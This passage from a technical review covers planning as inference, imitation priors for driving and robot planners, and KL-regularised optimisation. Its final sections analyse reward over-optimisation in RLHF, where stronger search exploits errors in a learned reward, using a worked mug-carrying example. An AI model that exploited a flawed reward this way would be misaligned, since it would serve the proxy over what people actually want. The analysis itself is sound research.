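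The problem comes from the kind of entropy that the model maximises. Gleave and Toyer split the entropy of whole trajectories into two parts (leaving out the fixed start and any discounting):

$$H(\tau)=\sum_t H(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)+\sum_t H(a_t\mid s_t).$$

The first sum measures uncertainty about what the world will do, and the second measures uncertainty about what the agent will do. Suppose action A has one certain result, action B has two equally likely results, and we know nothing else. Maximising the entropy of trajectories makes the three possible trajectories equally probable, so the model takes B two-thirds of the time just because B's result is random. *Causal entropy* is the second sum alone, and maximising it gives A and B equal probability. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes causal entropy as removing the "bonus entropy" that comes from the environment.

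*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) introduced this repair to inverse reinforcement learning. Its method selects the policy with the greatest causal entropy among those that match the demonstrators' average features. Each action may depend on past and present states but not on future ones, just as the drivers' choice of road can't depend on a barrier they haven't reached. The solution uses the ordinary backup with a soft maximum over actions, so it has the same form as Levine's repaired policy. In the level-crossing example, the method predicts an even split whatever the penalty per minute, and the other trips can then determine that penalty.

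The paper also proves that the causal-entropy policy has the lowest worst-case prediction error across all the ways people might truly behave that match the observed average features. The error is measured by the logarithm of the probability the policy gave to each action. Maximising the other kinds of entropy doesn't give this guarantee.

To test the method, the researchers simulated a helicopter with random disturbances and produced five imperfect demonstrations of hovering, each 100 steps long. They learned a cost function from the demonstrations and computed the best controller for it. Under the true cost, this controller was at least as good as the demonstrations and often better. An earlier method, maximum margin planning, did poorly because no cost function made the imperfect demonstrations optimal. The test shows that the method tolerates imperfect demonstrators, but not how much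 the causal correction matters, because the comparison left out the maximum-entropy method that Ziebart and colleagues had published in 2008.

*Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the two maximum-entropy methods are identical when every transition is certain. The correction is therefore unnecessary if a road network works like a fixed map, but it matters if a road may turn out to be blocked. In larger problems, the correction isn't always available. According to Gleave and Toyer, guided cost learning, a popular neural-network method, is well founded only for deterministic dynamics, and many of the main results for adversarial IRL, another such method, also require determinism.

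### Four kinds of inference

Chance creates another problem besides optimism. Suppose somebody wants to leave a building. The front has four doors, and one of them, chosen at random, unlocks when the person arrives. They can see which one it is, so they always get out. The back has a single door that works half the time. The front is better, but the person can't decide in advance which front door to use.

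Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues show that researchers have used "planning as inference" for several different calculations, and most of them give the wrong answer in this example. *Marginal inference* sums over all actions and outcomes. *MAP inference* finds the single most probable trajectory. *Marginal MAP* finds the best fixed list of actions, averaged over outcomes. The calculation they call *planning inference* finds the best policy, averaged over outcomes, so later actions can depend on what has happened.

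All four can be written as a search for a distribution $q$ over states and actions. With $\lambda$ as a scale for rewards, each search maximises

$$\frac1\lambda\Big(\mathbb E_q\big[\log p(\text{outcomes}\mid\text{actions})+\lambda R\big]+H_{\text{type}}(q)\Big),$$

and the types differ only in the entropy term $H_{\text{type}}$. The table gives the contribution of each step to that term, along with the probability of escape that each calculation assigns to the two exits. The marginal row assumes that the $N$ possible actions are equally likely in advance.

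| Inference | Entropy term per step | Front | Back |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Marginal, uniform actions | $H(s',a\mid s)-\log N$ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Marginal MAP | $H(s',a\mid s)-H(a)$ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Planning | $H(s'\mid s,a)$ | 1 | 0.5 |

Only planning inference selects the front. Marginal MAP fixes the choice of door before anyone knows which will unlock, and marginal inference scores the front as if the person would try a door at random. Algebraically, the entropy term for marginal MAP equals the one for planning minus the *mutual information* between state and action, which measures how much the action depends on the state, so marginal MAP in effect penalises plans that react to events.

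MAP inference can't react either, and it doesn't add up the probabilities of different ways of succeeding. If the back door led at random to one of two corridors, both ending in the street, the person would still get out half the time. But MAP would cut the back door's score to 0.25, because each successful trajectory would include only one corridor.

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues prove that the best value found by MAP, or by marginal inference with uniform actions, is never higher than the value found by marginal MAP, which is never higher than the true value found by planning inference. Marginal MAP is therefore the closest of the usual lower estimates, while marginal inference without the $\log N$ correction can only overestimate. But computing marginal MAP exactly is intractable even for an ordinary planning problem with one state variable, where the standard backward calculation performs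 exact planning inference.

When dynamics are deterministic, marginal MAP agrees with ordinary planning, just as MAP does. If the starting state is also known, the best policy visits only one state at each step, so a fixed list of actions contains everything the policy would do. To that extent, MAP planning is safe for a robot arm that reliably moves as commanded, but it is less safe when the arm works beside a person whose movements can't be predicted.

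Planning inference alone is still optimistic about the gamble, where there is nothing to react to. Its objective can also be written as the expected reward under $q$ minus $1/\lambda$ times the KL divergence of $q$'s dynamics from the true dynamics. The gamble is worth 2.0 at $\lambda=1$, 3.5 at $\lambda=2$, and −8.4 at $\lambda=0.1$. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the penalty for any departure from the true dynamics grows without bound, so the gamble's value approaches its expected reward of −9.25. Since $\lambda$ is the inverse of Levine's temperature, lowering the temperature without fixing $q$'s dynamics to the true ones makes the planner more optimistic. An engineer therefore has to get both the type of inference and the reward scale right, because the first determines how the planner accounts for reacting to events and the second determines its attitude to risk.

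### Tests of planning inference

Exact planning becomes too slow when the state has many interacting parts, as in a network of computers that can each fail. For such problems, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues developed *value belief propagation*, which approximates planning inference by passing numerical summaries between connected parts of the model until the summaries stop changing.

The first comparison of the methods used 5,000 random problems. Each had only four time steps, two possible actions and parts with two possible states, so the exact answers could be computed. When the dynamics were highly random, the new method estimated values and chose next actions better than the other types of inference, even when those were computed exactly. When the dynamics were nearly deterministic, exact MAP and exact marginal MAP did better. The theory predicts this, since all three methods are then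 calculating the same value and the only difference left is the new method's approximation error.

The researchers also designed a problem to expose the failure to react. An agent must be at a goal location on the last of seven time steps. While a dial is at its highest setting, the agent can jump precisely to any location it chooses, but the correct jump depends on where it is, and if it tries to stay at the goal, it moves at random. Turning the dial down makes any jump more likely to land on the goal. The reward for finishing there is 1 with the dial at its highest setting and 0.33 otherwise.

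Value belief propagation left the dial alone, waited until the last step, jumped to the goal and earned a reward of 1. The marginal MAP planner spent its first five actions turning the dial all the way down and earned 0.33. A perfect MAP planner would average about 0.13. The marginal MAP planner replanned at every step, but this didn't help because each new plan again treated the later actions as fixed. Many robots replan constantly, and this example shows that replanning alone doesn't make a planner value the ability to react. The problem was designed to make the difference visible, so the gap is little guide to how large it would be in typical tasks.

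The third test used six kinds of task from a 2011 planning competition, with ten versions of each. On the four kinds that were nearly deterministic, value belief propagation was competitive with the best existing methods. On the two more random kinds, a simulation called Game of Life and a computer-network task called SysAdmin, it clearly beat SOGBOFA-LC, a strong planner based on marginal MAP. Over all six, it roughly matched the best method for each kind of task. None of the tasks was as random as the synthetic problems where its advantage was greatest, so the competition results support the theory only for mild uncertainty.

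### Inferring a policy instead of a trajectory

Another approach is to stop treating the trajectory as the unknown. Tolpin (2026), in *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, puts a probability distribution over deterministic policies, each of which assigns one action to every state:

$$p(\pi)\propto\exp\big(J(\pi)\big),\qquad J(\pi)=\text{expected total reward of }\pi.$$

The calculation averages over chance and then applies the exponential, so a policy's luckiest outcomes affect its probability only through the average. In the gamble example, the policy that gambles has a probability of about 1 in 28,000, the same as under Levine's repair.

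Tolpin's first example shows why the order matters. An agent chooses once between two actions, each of which gives a reward of 1 with its own probability and otherwise nothing. If the first action always gives the reward and the second gives it half the time, the agent chooses the first with probability 0.62 under Tolpin's formula and 0.59 if individual outcomes are exponentiated. The gap is small because the rewards are small. With a reward of 10 instead of 1, the probabilities become 0.99 and 0.67. In a single choice like this, maximising expected reward plus entropy gives the same answer as Tolpin's formula.

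Those two methods give different results in the second example. The first action gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. The second gives no reward and is equally likely to end the task or return the agent to the same state. A deterministic policy that picks the second action keeps picking it until the task ends, so its total reward is 0. The first action therefore has a probability of $e/(1+e)\approx0.73$. An entropy-regularised policy chooses again each time it reaches the state, which makes the second action more attractive and lowers the probability of the first to about 0.55.

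The agents' average rewards differ less than these probabilities do. The entropy-regularised agent sometimes gets another chance to take the payment, so it earns about 0.71 on average, against 0.73 for an agent that draws one policy and keeps to it. When Tolpin's trained system acts, it draws a new action at every step instead of keeping to one policy. In this example, that would raise the average to about 0.84, although the posterior was computed for policies that never change their choice.

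Since there are usually too many policies to list, Tolpin approximates the posterior with ten simulated runs at a time, giving more weight to runs that earn more. A bad policy could still gain weight from a lucky run, so the runs share their luck, meaning that two runs that take the same action on the same visit to the same state get the same result. Tolpin tested this on a small slippery grid with a goal next to a swamp. With shared luck, the agent mostly stepped away from the swamp before heading for the goal, whereas with independent luck it often took the shortest path and risked slipping in.

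The larger experiments compared policy inference with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that maximises expected reward plus entropy. The results depended heavily on the scale of the rewards. In blackjack, where the best possible average is −0.06 per game, policy inference averaged −0.19 and soft actor-critic −0.32. When Tolpin multiplied the rewards by 10, or made the equivalent change to the entropy bonus, the two performed about equally, at −0.14 and −0.15. At 100 times the original scale, soft actor-critic did slightly better, at −0.08 against −0.12.

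In Triangle Tireworld, a driver must reach a destination on roads where a flat tyre without a spare ends the trip. In the easiest version reported, policy inference reached the goal on 47% of trips, compared with 58% for soft actor-critic. Dividing the rewards by five raised policy inference's success rate to 57%. In theory, larger rewards should concentrate the posterior on better policies, so the lower success rate with the original rewards probably comes from the approximate search. Soft actor-critic had a similar problem. When Tolpin divided its entropy bonus by five, its success rate in a harder version fell from 43% to 15%.

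Averaging over chance first removes the bias towards lucky outcomes, but it doesn't make a planner cautious. In the first version of a task about choosing university courses that a student may fail, the worst 5% of policy inference's results were −141 or lower, compared with −84 or lower for soft actor-critic. Policy inference's average was also worse, at −65 against −49. In the third version the averages were nearly equal, at −87 and −84, but the worst 5% of results were still lower for policy inference, at −174 or below compared with −148 or below. Tolpin doesn't claim that policy inference earns more reward in general, only that it leads to different behaviour. A designer who wants to avoid rare disasters would have to include that aim in the objective.

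## Planning with an imitation prior outside its training data

A designer may know exactly how often a mug slips but not what people would do in a kitchen where nobody has given a demonstration. A fitted prior still assigns probabilities to trajectories in that kitchen, as it does for any input. Whether it keeps a planner close to human behaviour depends on how reliable those probabilities are in new surroundings. Much of the evidence comes from driving simulators, where researchers can train a model in one town and test it on roads of a different shape.

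### A density over expert driving

In *Deep Imitative Models for Flexible Inference, Planning, and Control*, Rhinehart, McAllister and Levine trained a model on 25 hours of driving in one town of CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The model's input, the scene $\phi$, consists of laser readings of the surroundings, the car's recent positions and the state of the traffic light. Its output is a probability density $q(s\mid\phi)$ over the car's path $s$ for the next four seconds, represented as ten positions per second.

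The model computes each position on a path by projecting the car ahead at its current velocity, then adding a learned correction and Gaussian noise with a learned spread. The density of the whole path is the product of the densities of its 40 steps. Because each step depends on the earlier ones, the distribution can have several peaks, such as one for turning left at a junction and one for turning right.

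When the car has a destination, a route planner supplies waypoints $\mathcal G$ along the road, and the imitative planner looks for

$$s^*=\arg\max_s\big[\log q(s\mid\phi)+\log p(\mathcal G\mid s,\phi)\big].$$

The goal likelihood can be strict, allowing only paths that end at a waypoint, or soft. The soft version is a mixture of Gaussians with variance $\epsilon$ around the waypoints, so ending a path $d$ metres from the nearest one lowers the goal log-likelihood by roughly $d^2/2\epsilon$. The planner starts from random noise, which the model turns into a path, and adjusts the noise by gradient ascent on the objective. A simple controller then steers along the start of the path, and the planner plans again.

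With other traffic on the road, the soft version reached its destination without a collision in 92% of runs in the training town and 100% in a second town. Five earlier methods scored 81% to 92% in the training town and 38% to 66% in the second. Those methods worked from camera images and coarse commands such as "turn left", so the comparison isn't even.

A fairer comparison is with a planner that Rhinehart and colleagues built. It received the same inputs and had a learned model of how the car moves, but its hand-written objective penalized missing the waypoint and approaching obstacles. In towns without other traffic, both planners reached the destination in 96% of runs. With the hand-written objective, the car had red-light violation rates of 78% and 73% in the two towns and spent 14% and 20% of its time in the wrong lane. The imitation prior supplied driving conventions that the hand-written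 objective lacked, and with it the violation rates were 0.8% and 0% and the car was almost never in the wrong lane.

### Bad goals and potholes

If the prior restrains the planner, the planner should not follow goals that the expert would never pursue. Rhinehart and colleagues tested this by putting all the waypoints on the wrong side of the road, with ten runs in each of two towns. In the training town, the car reached its destination in all ten runs and spent only 0.3% of its time in the wrong lane. In the other town, it reached its destination in seven runs and spent only 3.2% of its time in the wrong lane.

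The researchers had to increase $\epsilon$ to get this result. If a waypoint lies 3.5 metres to the left of the correct lane, the penalty for staying in lane is about 6.1 at $\epsilon=1$ but only 0.6 at $\epsilon=10$. They knew the goals were wrong and could loosen them in advance, but an engineer who trusts the route planner would have no reason to do so.

They also report that in ordinary driving the chosen plans had an average log prior of about 104 and an average log goal likelihood of −4. They conclude that the prior mostly dominates. But the value of a log density depends on the units. If the positions are in metres, switching to centimetres would turn 104 into −264 without changing the plan. Each term's influence depends on how much it varies between candidate plans.

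In another test, half the waypoints were decoys, displaced at random with a standard deviation of 8 metres. The success rates were 70% and 50%. Some failures occurred at junctions, where a decoy could land on a road off the route. The prior can't rule out the decoy there, because both roads are normal places to drive.

A final test added a penalty for hitting potholes, which were absent from the training data. In the training town, the number of potholes hit fell from 177 to 10 out of 230, while the success rate fell from 100% to 90%. In the second town, hits fell from 82 to 35 out of 154, and the success rate fell from 100% to 70%. The car avoided potholes by driving nearer the centreline, and its time in the wrong lane rose to 1.5% in both towns. The success rates are rough because each town had only ten runs, but the planner clearly found a manoeuvre that nobody had demonstrated, and it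 still drove mostly as the expert did.

The density could also identify bad plans. On 1,650 new scenes from familiar surroundings, the researchers planned towards points the expert had reached and towards points 2.5 metres off the road. A threshold on the planning score flagged 97.5% of the off-road plans and 10.6% of the good ones. Of the flagged plans, 90.2% were bad, but this figure assumes that half of all plans are bad. If only one plan in 100 were bad, about 8% of flagged plans would be bad.

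These tests are the most favorable conditions for using the prior to restrain the planner. The goals were wrong or the hazards were new, but the roads were similar to those the model was trained on, so its density estimates were reliable.

### When the density is wrong

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, tested the same kind of planner on roads that the training town lacked. Their benchmark, CARNOVEL, includes hills, roundabouts and turns that are not right angles. On roundabouts, only 20% of the planner's runs reached the destination without a traffic violation or an accident.

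On an unfamiliar road, the density is an extrapolation and can make a bad plan look either worse or better than it is. Making a bad plan look worse does no harm, but making it look good can lead the planner to choose it, because the planner searches for the highest score.

Suppose 1,000 plans would end in a crash, and a correct model would give each a log density 10 below that of the one safe plan. If the model's errors on the bad plans are independent, with a standard deviation of 4, each bad plan has a 0.6% chance of outscoring the safe one. About six of the 1,000 will do so, and the planner will choose one of them. A separately learned reward can fail under search in the same way, but here the error is in the prior, which was supposed to keep the planner close to the expert.

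### Scoring plans with several models

The remedy that Filos and colleagues propose is *robust imitative planning*. They train several density models, each on a random resample of the demonstrations and from different starting parameters. The models tend to agree where data are plentiful and to disagree where they are scarce, so their disagreement is a measure of *epistemic uncertainty*, the uncertainty that more data could remove. The planner then maximises either the lowest score that any model gives a plan or the average of the models' scores:

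$$\arg\max_s\Big[\min_k\log q_k(s\mid\phi)+\log p(\mathcal G\mid s)\Big]\quad\text{or}\quad\arg\max_s\Big[\tfrac1K\sum_k\log q_k(s\mid\phi)+\log p(\mathcal G\mid s)\Big].$$

With three models, three plans for a roundabout and invented log densities:

| Plan | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Worst | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive across the island | 10 | −20 | −15 | −20 | −8.3 | 10 |
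| Go round the wrong way | −18 | 9 | −20 | −20 | −9.7 | 9 |
| Go round correctly | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

A planner that uses only model 1 drives across the island, and one that uses only model 2 goes around it the wrong way. A planner that uses either the worst-case or the average score takes the correct route. An optimistic planner, which uses the highest score, drives across the island.

We have to average the logarithms of the models' densities. If we averaged the densities first and then took the logarithm, driving across the island would score 8.9 and the correct route 4.3, because one very large density outweighs two tiny ones. When we average the logarithms, a very low density under a single model can be enough to rule out a plan.

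In the earlier example with 1,000 bad plans, averaging five models with independent errors would cut the standard deviation from 4 to 1.8. The chance that the planner picks a bad plan would then be about one in 90,000. Real ensembles gain less, because their members learn from the same demonstrations and so share some errors. If all three models gave the route across the island a high score, neither rule would reject it.

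### Turns, hills and roundabouts

Filos and colleagues ran 70 trials on unusual turns, 40 on hills and 50 on roundabouts. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the standard errors that they report:

| Score used for planning | Turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 74 ± 11 | 70 ± 11 | 20 ± 9 |
| Best member (optimistic) | 69 ± 9 | 75 ± 0 | 6 ± 10 |
| Average | 84 ± 14 | 98 ± 8 | 38 ± 6 |
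| Worst member | 87 ± 14 | 88 ± 13 | 42 ± 6 |

Both robust versions did better than the single model on every kind of road, but the standard errors are large. If we treat the errors as independent, the worst-case version's lead on turns is smaller than the standard error of the difference. Its lead on roundabouts and the average version's lead on hills are each about twice the standard error. The optimistic planner's 6% success rate on roundabouts fits the explanation that high scores there are often mistaken. The best version still failed on more than half of the roundabout runs.

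Poor perception probably doesn't fully explain the failures on these roads, because a different imitation method that received the simulator's true state instead of sensor readings still scored only 3% on turns, 5% on hills and 0% on roundabouts. When the planner could choose only among 64 typical paths from the demonstrations, it ran 20 times faster and did just as well in familiar scenes, but it did noticeably worse in unfamiliar ones, perhaps because a path that was normal in the training town doesn't fit a roundabout.

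They also tested whether each method's uncertainty could warn of a crash, by collecting 50 scenes per method that led to one and measuring the uncertainty four seconds earlier. The single model's likelihood was no use as a warning, although a score of this kind had detected nearly all the off-road plans in familiar scenes. We would expect this if the planner had searched for a plan with a high likelihood and found one whose likelihood was wrongly high. Rana and colleagues' proposal to treat a low prior probability as a warning would fail here for the same reason.

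The variance of the log densities across the ensemble helped predict crashes. In the invented example, model 1 gives the route across the island a good score of 10, but the three models' scores for that route have a variance of 172, compared with 0.7 for the correct route.

An adaptive version of the method hands control to the expert when this variance passes a threshold, then trains on the expert's demonstrations. Success on the hardest tasks rose with the number of demonstrations. Filos and colleagues note that a model updated this way needs many demonstrations and can forget what it learned earlier.

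In both sets of CARLA experiments, the "expert" was the simulator's own rule-based autopilot, so the density measured resemblance to a program. The results are only indirect evidence of whether a prior would keep a planner close to people. The ensemble's one test on real driving was a forecasting task with recordings from Boston and Singapore. The worst-case version's error in the predicted final position was about 9% lower than a single model's (7.5 versus 8.2 in Boston, 8.1 versus 8.9 in Singapore). The researchers could not control how the data were split, so the test scenes were new but not necessarily unusual.

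### Guided diffusion planners

Many recent planners, such as *Motion Planning Diffusion*, use costs to guide a diffusion model. *BeyondMimic* (2025), which presents a system for humanoid robots, explains that each step follows the gradient of the log prior minus the gradient of a task cost, which is Bayes' rule in gradient form. As in the MAP objective, the prior helps determine the plan, but the planner samples plans instead of looking for the most probable one.

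In *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance*, Zheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained such a prior on human driving. Their model generates paths for the car and nearby vehicles together, and objectives added at run time can make the driving safer, more comfortable or faster without retraining. On nuPlan, a benchmark built from real-world driving, it scored higher than other learned planners and roughly matched or beat rule-based ones. Adding an existing post-processing step raised its score further. Zheng and colleagues also say that learned planners can produce poor plans in unfamiliar scenes, which is why many methods use rules to correct or filter those plans.

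A good overall benchmark score doesn't show how well a planner handles new kinds of road. *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests its planner separately on familiar and unfamiliar roads. The planner is trained on 40 urban scenarios, then evaluated in 400 runs on those scenarios and 100 on motorways and parts of the map that were not in its training data.

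Guidance also introduces errors. Planners often train a second network to predict how good a half-denoised trajectory will be once it is fully denoised, and use the network's gradient as the guide. *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning* (2025) points out that the usual training method, which minimises squared error, only approximates the exact guide, and analyses how the gap grows with the number of dimensions. To correct for this, it projects each guided trajectory back towards the region that the training data occupy. *Motion Planning Diffusion* uses a simpler safeguard, limiting how far the planner can move a trajectory from the prior's prediction at each denoising step.

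Staying close to the data can also prevent a planner from doing the task. *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner* (2025) describes planners that learned from trajectories with a fixed start and end. When a user adds a stop along the way, these planners often produce poor or impossible paths because they favour trajectories like those in their training data over new combinations of familiar parts.

Another approach is to compare the consequences of an action with the demonstrations. *ReGuide* (2026) uses a learned model to predict the state that a series of actions will lead to, and penalises the squared distance between that state and a target state:

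$$\delta(A)=\lVert d(z,A)-z^*\rVert^2.$$

Here $z$ is the current state, $A$ the proposed actions, $d$ the prediction and $z^*$ the target, all in the compressed form that the policy's image encoder produces. The prediction model learns from the policy's failures as well as its successes, so it has some data on what happens when the robot drifts from the demonstrations. The penalty can bring a robot back after a small error if a familiar state is nearby. A model trained in a town without roundabouts would have no such state to aim for on a roundabout.

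Planning can help in unfamiliar situations. In *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025), a simulated vehicle learned a navigation objective from four expert trajectories. The test then widened the area of possible starting points from 1 by 1 metre to 40 by 40 metres. A planner using the learned objective handled many more of the new starts than an imitation policy did, although it looked at most 3 metres ahead. The objective evidently still guided the planner towards the goal far from the training data, where the policy had no demonstrated action to copy.

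### Using the prior only to start the search

Other planners use demonstrations only to choose where the search starts, and then score plans without them. In the earlier example of the hot pan, the demonstrations kept a clearance of 30 cm and the task required 40 cm. With equal widths for the prior and the penalty, the MAP planner stopped at 35 cm. A planner that starts at 30 cm and then minimises only the penalty would move to 40 cm. It would satisfy the requirement, but nothing in its objective would preserve other features of the demonstrated motion.

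*Motion Planning Diffusion* notes that a planner which draws a sample from the prior and then optimises it can end up far from the prior. This is a problem if the prior came from people. In the test with waypoints on the wrong side of the road, such a planner would start in the correct lane and move to the wrong one as it optimised the sample.

*PRISM* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses a prior in this way for robots that work from camera images. A small network takes the current image and a goal image and predicts a Gaussian distribution over actions. The planner multiplies this distribution by its own broad default, samples candidate action sequences from the result, and predicts their outcomes with a *world model*, a learned model of how actions change the scene. It scores each sequence only by the distance between the predicted outcome and the goal.

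In four simulated tasks, the prior raised success by 12 to 35 percentage points. A planner with the prior and 32 candidates per round did better than one with 128 candidates and no prior. In one task, none of the 10,000 demonstrations had reached the goal. Carrying out the prior's average action in that task succeeded 7% of the time, but planning from the prior succeeded 60% of the time. A planner with no prior and four times as many candidates succeeded about 44% of the time. A prior can therefore be a useful starting point for planning even if it would be a poor objective.

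The multiplication also reduces the effect of a vague prior. If the default has a standard deviation of 1 and the prior one of $\sigma$, the prior's mean gets a weight of $1/(1+\sigma^2)$. When Wang and colleagues replaced the recorded actions in the demonstrations with random ones, the average predicted standard deviation in a block-pushing task rose from 0.53 to 4.49, which would reduce the weight from 78% to 5%. Success fell to 61%, about the same as the 59% without a prior.

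Random actions are errors that are easy to detect because they make the demonstrations visibly inconsistent. In an unfamiliar scene, the predicted standard deviation is itself an extrapolation and may be too small. The researchers acknowledge that a wrong and overconfident prior can make planning worse. On two real robots, the prior raised successes from 10 to 14 and from 12 to 18 out of 40 trials, but the researchers say more trials are needed.

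*PILOT* (Liu, Cui and Desingh, 2026) plans toward a sequence of subgoals, and starts its search for each one from actions suggested by a robot policy. Given an instruction such as putting a cup in a bowl, a video model generates a short video of the task, and the planner takes six frames as subgoals. For each subgoal, the planner samples variations on the suggested actions, keeps those whose predicted outcomes are closest to the subgoal, and samples again around them. The score doesn't measure how close the variations stay to the suggested actions, so the search can move away from those actions.

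In 80 trials on a real arm, this method succeeded 68.8% of the time, compared with 55.0% without the policy's suggestions and 13.8% for the policy alone. The suggestions added 11 successes, eight of them in one of the four tasks. The subgoals contributed more than the suggestions did, since the planner never succeeded when it aimed directly at a picture of the finished task. The policy only started the search, but its 40 training demonstrations also shaped the objective, because the video model that generated the subgoals had learned from them too.

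A planner that uses the prior only as a starting point avoids searching for high values of an unreliable density, but it still searches for favourable errors in the world model. Liu and colleagues list such errors among the causes of failure. With a short search, the final plan may still resemble the demonstrations, but nothing in the objective preserves that resemblance as the search gets longer. Both papers measure task success, not how closely the motions resemble those of people.

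### Planning with uncertain dynamics

A planner can also go wrong because the world responds to actions in a way that its data didn't cover. Jeong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reflect-then-Plan*, address this for agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings and can't experiment. Their method is a version of control as inference in which a policy learned from the recordings serves as the prior over actions. As the agent acts, it updates a belief about which dynamics it is facing, represented by a variable $m$. It then plans as follows:

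1. Draw several values of $m$ from the present belief.
2. For each value, simulate action sequences drawn from the prior policy.
3. Weight each sequence by the exponential of its predicted total reward, rescaled so that the weights for that value of $m$ sum to one.
4. Average the weighted sequences over all the values of $m$, carry out the first action and repeat.

The prior stays in the objective because the result is an estimate of the posterior mean. The belief about $m$ comes only from what the agent has observed. If the planner also conditioned that belief on success, it would give more weight to dynamics that make the task easy. This is the same optimism that Levine's correction removes for random transitions.

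Averaging plans that pass an obstacle on different sides can still cause a collision, as in the mug example. Jeong and colleagues note that sampling a single plan may suit such problems better, but they kept the average because it worked well in their tests.

The agents learned from recordings of fairly skilled movement by three simulated robots, then started in states taken from recordings of random movement. The planner improved on the prior policy in all nine combinations of three learning methods and three robots. In seven, it also did better than LOOP, an earlier planner that penalises disagreement between models but doesn't maintain a belief about the dynamics. On one two-legged robot, a prior policy scored 109 from ordinary starts but 65 from unfamiliar ones. LOOP raised the lower score to 86, and the new planner raised it to 93. In eight of the nine combinations, the score with planning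 from unfamiliar starts remained below the prior policy's score from ordinary starts.

In a further test, they changed the dynamics themselves by disabling a joint or altering the ground under a running robot:

| Change | Prior policy | LOOP | Reflect-then-Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled joint | 5,295 | 6,088 | 6,190 |
| Hill | 327 | 950 | 1,224 |
| Gentle slope | 1,087 | 2,363 | 2,435 |
| Steep slope | 2,123 | 3,245 | 6,238 |
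| Field | 1,205 | 2,774 | 3,345 |

The numbers are average total rewards. The new method did best in every case, by a wide margin on the steep slope and by a small margin with the disabled joint and on the gentle slope. Performance still dropped sharply on the hill and the gentle slope. The belief can cover only the kinds of dynamics that the model learned to represent. Jeong and colleagues suggest training on artificially varied data to widen that range.

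## What harder search does to the true objective

Demonstrations can supply the prior, while people's comparisons between pairs of outcomes supply the objective. A model learns a reward from these comparisons, and that reward takes the place of the likelihood. A temperature parameter sets how strongly the planner favours high reward. Lowering the temperature never reduces the average learned reward, but whether the true objective also rises depends on how wrong the learned reward is about the options the search favours.

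### Reward minus a penalty for leaving the prior

Let $\pi_0(\tau)$ be the reference policy's distribution over trajectories and $\hat r(\tau)$ the learned reward. The planner looks for the distribution $p$ that maximises

$$\mathbb E_p[\hat r(\tau)]-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_0),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_\tau p(\tau)\log\frac{p(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)},$$

where $\alpha$ is the temperature. To solve this, define

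$$p^*(\tau)=\frac{\pi_0(\tau)\exp\big(\hat r(\tau)/\alpha\big)}{Z},$$

with $Z$ chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives $\hat r=\alpha\log(p^*/\pi_0)+\alpha\log Z$. If we substitute this into the objective, $\pi_0$ cancels out and leaves

$$\alpha\log Z-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $p$. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when $p=p^*$, so $p^*$ is the unique optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof for whole trajectories. $p^*$ is the posterior given by Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and $\exp(\hat r/\alpha)$ as the likelihood. Koert and colleagues' planner produces a distribution of the same form. If transitions are random, $p$ must also keep the true dynamics, as in Levine's correction, or the plan will again depend on lucky transitions.

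For example, people might carry the mug in three ways. They usually carry it in an ordinary way, which scores 1 on the true objective, and sometimes carefully, which scores 2. Once in 1,000 times, somebody takes an hour, which scores 0 because the tea is cold, but the learned reward for this is 4.

| Temperature | Ordinary | Careful | Hour-long | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
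| No search | 0.900 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.757 | 0.226 | 0.017 | 1.28 | 1.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.442 | 0.359 | 0.198 | 1.95 | 1.16 |
| 0.25 | 0.005 | 0.032 | 0.963 | 3.92 | 0.07 |

The learned reward rises all the way down the table, while the true reward rises a little and then falls sharply. A planner that takes the mode carries the mug carefully only in the narrow range of temperatures between 0.435 and 0.453. At higher temperatures it chooses the ordinary way, and at lower ones it chooses the hour-long way.

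The ratio of two options' probabilities under $p^*$ is the ratio of their priors times the exponential of their reward difference divided by $\alpha$. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the exponential outweighs any fixed ratio of priors, so all the probability goes to the highest-reward option with nonzero prior probability. Gaussian and neural-network priors rarely give a trajectory a probability of exactly zero, so they rule out almost nothing in this limit. Choosing an option with certainty incurs a penalty of only $\alpha\log(1/\pi_0)$. For the hour-long carry at $\alpha=0.25$, the penalty is 0.25 × 6.9, or about 1.7, while the average learned reward rises by 2.9.

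### Fine-tuning a language model as inference

A language model is a probability distribution over texts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers ask people which of two texts they prefer, train a reward model to predict their answers, and then train the language model to produce texts that the reward model scores highly. They usually add a KL penalty for departing from the language model's original behaviour. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets training with this penalty as approximating the posterior $p^*$, with the original language model as the prior.

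Without the penalty, the best policy produces only the highest-scoring text. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would be undesirable even if the reward were perfect, because the model would lose its variety and its probabilities would no longer reflect uncertainty. The penalty preserves some of the original distribution.

Korbak and colleagues separate the choice of a target distribution from the problem of approximating it. In their account, over-optimisation is a fault in the target. In the mug example at a temperature of 0.25, a more exact algorithm would find the hour-long carry more reliably, and an algorithm that stopped early would score better on the true objective. They also mention that the learned reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF training, which their account doesn't explain.

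### True quality against distance from the reference

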